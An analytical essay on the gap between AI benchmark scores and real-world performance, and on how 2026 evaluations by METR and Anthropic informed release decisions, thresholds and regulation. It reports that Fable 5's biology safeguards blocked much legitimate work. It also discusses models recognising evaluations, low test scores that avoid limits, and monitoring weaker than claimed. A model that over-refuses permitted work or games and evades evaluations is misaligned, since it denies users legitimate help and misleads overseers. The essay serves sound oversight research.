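METR's recent assessments of new models rely on a mixture of evidence. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026, drawing mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks how AI is changing research there. It also considered the trend in earlier models and ran a few tests of its own. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, using five tasks and ten working days of access to the model.

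One test in both assessments was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Such a contest has no maximum score, because a faster run is always better, so it takes longer to saturate than a set of pass-or-fail tasks. But the winning time is hard to convert into a time horizon, and it measures only one kind of research. In another test, Mythos 5.1 had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. On a similar task in June, Mythos 5 had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, which a software test with a fixed goal would not have revealed.

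The developer's evidence covers far more than METR could test in ten days, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summaries of both assessments before METR approved the final text.

When a test is saturated, evaluators can still partly judge a model by the trend across earlier ones. In June, METR could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities from its tasks, but it judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, and additional information from Anthropic supported this. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This reasoning works as long as each model is a moderate step up from the last. A model far above the trend would also have solved nearly all of the 38 tasks, so METR could have learned of the jump only from Anthropic or from the model's use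 after release.

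## How far test results differ from results in real work

AI companies use their own models every day, so they can see how often the models succeed at work that wasn't designed as a test. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October these agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March.

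Benchmarks would suggest a much higher rate. On the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues describe, the best public models complete half of those that take a skilled person about 27 hours. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, as in the earlier example, these models should complete nearly nine in ten tasks that take a person two to four hours.

| Time a person would need | OpenAI's agents, March | OpenAI's agents, October | Expected from a 27-hour horizon |
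|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 88% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 79% |

OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker models in October than the best ones METR tested in November, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

### How OpenAI counted successes

Real tasks have no answer key. In OpenAI's September edition, an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the success rate over all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how the uncertain ones turned out. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

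Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed since March. These choices affect the overall success rate because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If they later asked for three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

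The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI's September edition found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this bias.

OpenAI's 25% success rate on coding tasks for running models counts only tasks the agents completed without human help. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) may overstate the failure rate when it describes the agents as failing 75% of the tasks. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

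Agents that often fail can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and the researcher spends half an hour explaining the task and checking the result. If the researcher does the task by hand after every failure, the average time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

which is a saving of almost 30%. The agent would waste time if explaining and checking took more than about an hour and 23 minutes.

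OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable despite their flaws. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Researchers interviewed for the same report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

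### Benchmark horizons and internal ones

Naam compares the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks imply. The benchmark length is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

Naam estimated the benchmark figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons, rather than taking it directly from METR's tests. The ratios of 33 and 41 use estimates for the models behind the companies' figures. A second comparison uses the most advanced model as of 1 September, which has an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The choice of model alone changes the ratio by a factor of about four.

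OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October rates at typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, reaches 80% success at a task length of about 16 minutes, which is reasonably close.

The 26.7-hour figure looks less reliable. The best public models METR tested reached about the same length in November, but at 50% success. With the slope assumed above, their 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 133 therefore depends heavily on the conversion from index scores, while the ratio of 33 roughly agrees with results on METR's own tasks.

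Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the real tasks may be impossible. The first is a reasonable objection to the ratio of 133 but a weak one to the ratio of 33.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic is far ahead, because the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so nobody can convert it into a rate of unaided success. Even if Anthropic's agents do much better, OpenAI's and Google's would still fall well short of what their benchmark scores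 imply.

The objection about impossible tasks deserves more weight. METR can drop a task that nobody can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 54% and 41% of the possible ones in the two bands, and the estimated 80% horizon would double to about 34 minutes. But impossible tasks would have to make up roughly half of all delegated tasks to explain the whole gap between OpenAI's October rates and those expected from a 27-hour horizon.

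METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for staff who know the code. If so, and if such staff work four times as fast as newcomers, the ratio of 33 would shrink to about 8. Statistical error in METR's horizons matters less, because even the very wide interval Cotra reports for Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower end only a little below half the central estimate. Several of these differences could together explain most of the gap, but the published figures don't show how large each one is.

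Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. Curves fitted to OpenAI's two bands give a similar result at 80% but a different one at 50%:

| Estimated horizon inside OpenAI | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

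The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months that METR measured. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. Both March figures and the 80% figure for October are extrapolations to tasks shorter than two hours, and a change in what researchers delegated would distort all four figures. Still, progress may well have been slow for users who need reliable results and fast for those who can tolerate frequent failures.

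### What controlled trials found

Randomised trials can show how the same work would have gone without AI, which company records can't. In a trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI help, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in 2025 and found that AI models from early that year slowed them down. Those models are now long out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up considerably. The report also calls the method unreliable, for reasons related to how useful the models had become.

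Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for only four of them. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the study, the remaining seven fall from 14 hours to 13, and the researchers measure a saving of only 7%.

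Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A developer who finishes three tasks in parallel in three hours, instead of one after another in six, has doubled their output. But each task took three hours instead of two, so a trial that times single tasks could record a slowdown. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested. It has since explored other methods, such as using software to estimate time savings from records of agents' work.

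In November METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The Rundown AI reports that benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no comparison group and so couldn't rule out other causes. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the measure relies on benchmarks, it can't show whether progress has sped up on work that benchmarks leave out.

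A laboratory trial found a sharper contrast with test results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Written tests had been more alarming. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models answer expert-level science questions well, and this ability was part of why developers worried about novices making biological weapons.

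A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a useful amount of help. If the researchers split the novices evenly and about half of those without AI completed a given task, the two groups' success rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit of ten points. The result also does not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026.

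A written test question describes the problem completely, but a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and carry out the advice by hand. The experiment can fail at any of these steps even if the model knows the answer.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Real work also requires consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions.

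| What the model has to do | Score of the top five models |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly on a single try | 96–98% |
| Succeed at least once in a family | 100% |
| Succeed every time in a family | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The actual average is only slightly lower, so mistakes seem to be scattered over many families. No top model failed every time in any family. These models made mistakes on questions they could answer, and a benchmark that allows several tries would hide those mistakes completely. The difference was far larger for the weakest model, which succeeded at least once in nearly every family but was consistently right in fewer than one in five.

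Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text or symbols, so users can't always fix the problem by paying for more reasoning.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and concludes that even the best model gets about one easy question in 13 wrong. That is too pessimistic, because the remaining 7.6% is the share of question families in which the model made at least one mistake. On single tries, the top models were wrong only 2 to 4% of the time. With 136 families, the margin of error on the 92.4% is also about 4 or 5 points. And because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, the error rate on ordinary easy questions could be quite different.

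Small error rates add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. Agents can do better if they notice and fix their mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues say that models struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

### Why real work is different

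As Kapoor and colleagues argued, developers can train models for any task that software can grade. Newsroom America notes that rewarding models for correct results has made them better at coding and mathematics, but that this is harder to do when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Test scores may therefore rise faster than performance on work with unclear goals.

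Even OpenAI's data includes little high-level planning. Its September edition sorted agents' output by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents produced more in every category than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People had already set the goal for most of the tasks used to calculate the success rates, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of everything researchers do.

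Missing context is another common explanation. A benchmark task has to include everything needed to solve it, while a colleague's request usually assumes knowledge of earlier decisions and local habits. But agents can sometimes find this knowledge themselves. OpenAI's staff say that agents are excellent at fixing problems with the company's own research infrastructure, which no outsider would know. Attendance at several teams' office hours for such problems fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Missing context may be much less of an obstacle when it is recorded in code and logs than when it exists only in people's heads.

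Some work passes every automatic check but still isn't good enough. METR found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the projects they were written for. Maintainers can reject a working change if it is hard to read or will cause trouble later, and test suites rarely cover either problem.

In mathematics, a plausible manuscript can contain an error that only a careful reader finds. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Checking proofs by computer avoids this problem, but few other kinds of work have an equivalent check.

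Most tests also leave out the person using the model, who can make the result better or worse. OpenAI's researchers kept many long tasks from failing by stepping in, so a score for unaided work understates what they and their agents achieve together. The laboratory novices had much less knowledge to help them spot a bad suggestion or ask a better question. A model could therefore be very useful to an expert and of little use to a beginner, even though its benchmark score is the same for both.

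### When tests understate what models achieve

Tests can also understate what AI systems can do, the opposite of the gap Naam describes, because a test can't measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. Clark reported in *Import AI 466* (July 2026) that AI systems had completed week-long programming tasks on MirrorCode, a new benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, although they couldn't yet solve the hardest ones. The tasks in METR's older set were too short to show directly that AI systems could complete work of that length.

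A model with a low success rate can also produce important results. Kelly and colleagues contrast models' mistakes on easy questions with achievements such as AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and software can check it. If an agent fails 99 times and succeeds once, the failures only cost money. The 80% horizon is therefore the wrong measure for such work, though it may be too lenient for an agent that handles customers' payments.

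Tests of judgement may miss some achievements too. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Yet people at OpenAI told the company that Codex, its coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They credited humans with the ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. These are recollections from inside a company with an interest in the story, and nobody has measured how much Codex contributed. But a model can contribute to a good idea without being able to do a whole research project.

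### What would let scores predict use

Benchmark scores would be more useful if people could convert them into success rates at work. A doctor can't use a blood test until someone has compared its results with patients' health, and AI evaluators have few such comparisons. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish some data. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, and Naam wants Anthropic and others to match the detail OpenAI provides.

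The most informative data would cover the same models on both benchmarks and real tasks, with human times estimated the same way for both. Companies would also need to record how much help each agent received and why it failed. Without the reasons for failure, nobody can tell whether an agent failed because the request was impossible or because it lacked the skill, and Naam's ratio will remain hard to interpret.

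A company could remove the effect of people choosing which tasks to delegate by giving agents a random sample of its staff's tasks, including those people would normally do themselves. It could also run each new model on a fixed set of past tasks, where a rise in success could not come from staff learning what to delegate. The company would have to keep those tasks out of its training data and replace them as the work changed.

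Measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points requires about 96 tasks. A company that wanted a separate rate for each combination of ten kinds of work and four ranges of task length would need nearly 4,000. OpenAI's agents already do far more tasks than that, so most of the effort would go into judging the results. Experts would have to check at least a sample of the AI classifier's verdicts.

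With such data for several generations of models, researchers could estimate how success rates at each kind of work vary with benchmark scores. They could then predict a new model's success rates from its scores alone, publish the predictions before anyone used the model for work, and later compare them with the actual rates.

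## Whether decisions improve when they rest on imperfect tests

Companies release new models long before anyone could finish comparisons like these, so they must decide using the tests they have. Anthropic published a good deal in 2026 about how it does this, and outside reviewers added more. Each of its decisions raises two questions, whether a different test result would have changed the decision and whether the decision reflected the uncertainty in the test.

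### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Evaluators can test for CB-1 fairly directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps towards a biological weapon, with or without a model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial with 153 novices. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices in this way. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

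CB-2 is harder to test because nobody can ask experts to develop a new weapon, so Anthropic uses stand-in problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Participants worked with the model on one of two research problems, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

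Other results were much less alarming. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better software might have produced better reports.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. The estimated time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, so the conclusion depends on how much weight each result gets. Without a rule set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether any plausible result would have changed the decision.

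In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research have to apply for it. Keeping the safeguards was a cautious response to an unclear result. But "some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and these might call for different precautions.

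Safeguards also have drawbacks, and companies can measure some of them more easily than the danger. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company will hear from biologists whose harmless questions are blocked but not from people who get dangerous help, so if it adjusts its safeguards according to the errors it sees, it may loosen them too far.

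Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Each new model does a little better than the last, but they share certain faults, such as poor judgement about which technical details matter. If someone finds a way around those faults, the models could suddenly become far more useful. An exercise before release has a fair chance of catching a jump that comes with a new model, but it can't catch one that comes from a better way of using a model already released, like the two settings that tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3. A finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore needs an expiry date, as does any claim that a model can't do something.

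The thresholds can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. The new definitions may be better, but they make it harder to compare verdicts on successive models.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic uses tests and other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these arguments and has more than once accepted the conclusion but rejected the case for it.

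In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

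On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests had since shown the model failing at key research skills, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. That evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

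Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that aims to give models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

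If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the case for their safety depends on an upper bound on what they can do, which is the kind of claim that tests support least well. That case also gets weaker with every stronger model, even if the company's precautions stay the same.

By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a wave of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The evaluations helped change what the companies did because models behaved unexpectedly during them, not because of a score.

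### The assessment of research acceleration

METR got much deeper access for its next project, the November study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

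The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
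| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

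Access to unreleased models mattered to these results because their scores rule out a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could still argue for that pattern. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

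The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had stated in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

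In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Cotra concluded from the later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it did not reach the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

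Part of this disagreement comes from how people apply a threshold to an uncertain measurement. Suppose a rule takes effect when progress doubles, and the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that acts only on its best estimate would carry on, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out a doubling would stop. Both could report the same measurement honestly, so a useful rule has to specify in advance which approach the company will use.

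### Access, redaction and independence

Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a note at the top, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

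Redaction had been a smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The November study dealt more directly with how a company improves its models, which is what its competitors most want to know. Evaluators with deeper access may therefore be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

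*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that major companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. Access only gives evaluators the opportunity to collect evidence. They still have to choose a question, gather data that could contradict the company's account, and interpret the data correctly. Other people then need to see enough of the data to check that interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty can't check its judgement.

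Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones, which is almost impossible if an evaluator publishes only a verdict.

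In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

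METR published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's reports despite these ties, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. Its lack of authority is a more serious problem, because it could report that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold but couldn't require the company to act. Secrecy is easier to solve, because a company can still give a regulator or legislature information that would help a competitor. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

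### Limits based on measured capability

Some AI leaders now want to slow development at agreed points, which would make test results matter much more. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model.

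Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) answers for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. First, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. Second, developers can change a model's loss by changing how they train it or format the evaluation. Third, a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

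OpenAI's older models illustrate why loss alone is not enough:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Companies also measure loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at each company but not the values.

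Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing other figures too, including how well people oversee AI agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power. Using several measures makes it harder for a developer to get around a limit through improvements that one measure misses. However, the AECI still has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it is based on.

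Developers normally work hard to get high scores, but if a score above a limit meant a delay, they would benefit from a low one. Low scores are easy to get with a poor harness or too few attempts, so whoever runs such tests would need the access and the motivation to get the model's best performance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes five principles for legislation proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Under that limit, companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and an interval like METR's would often leave that open to dispute.

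### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require companies to test and disclose, but let them choose the tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the serious risks they find. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

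Some of these duties depend on how much computation was used to train a model. SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some of the strongest in the world. The law's general duties still cover a company that has trained even one model above that threshold, but a rule that applies to individual models could miss some of the strongest ones.

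Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, argues that even a perfectly reliable warning is useful only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would yet stop a model because of its test results. The second claim is fair for the American state laws but a little too strong for Europe, where the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. For AI that public bodies use, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on performance measurement and procurement already provides the authority to demand continuous evaluation.

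### False assurance or no information

Critics worry that tests can make decisions worse by making people feel safer than they are. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, apply economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people judged by a metric start to improve the metric instead of what it was meant to track. AI makes this problem worse because models can recognise an evaluation and even detect its purpose. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) add that the companies selling AI help design the evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

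The published decisions support some of this worry. Readers of Anthropic's August report learned that the company's speed-up was less than twofold, but not how unsure the company was. METR's October review suggests that readers could also have trusted the company's monitoring too much.

But we know about both problems because someone checked. Without METR's work, the public would have had only Anthropic's account, and experts would probably have kept underestimating how fast the company's models were improving. In most of these cases, the kind of default Manheim warns about would have been to release the model, perhaps with fewer safeguards. A weak test does harm when people overrate it, as the value-of-information calculation showed, and outside review is one of the few things that can correct that mistake.

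A few decisions at one company can't settle whether imperfect tests help. To build a better record, the developer would write down its planned action before each test, along with its estimate of the chance that the model has the dangerous ability and the results that would change its plan. Afterwards it would add the result, its revised estimate and what it actually did. Evaluators would retest the same model a year or two later with better methods to find out whether it had the ability all along, so they could discover a wrong verdict without waiting for a catastrophe.

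With enough entries, anyone could calculate whether the tests had improved the estimates. One measure of error is the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, counted as 1 if the model had the ability and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a developer lowers its estimate from 20% to 5% after a clean test. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.0025 if the model lacks the ability, but rises from 0.64 to about 0.90 if the model has it. Over many models, useful tests would lower the average error, and tests that give false assurance would raise it. Anyone could also count how often a result had changed a plan.

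One company would take years to build up a convincing record. Even after 30 clean verdicts, none later reversed, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence), so developers would need to pool their results. It would still be hard to know whether safeguards had prevented any harm, although models of similar ability with weaker safeguards would offer a rough comparison.

Developers already write down some of what such a record needs. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate and said whether it thought that estimate was too high or too low. It could have included both in the public version by adding one sentence.
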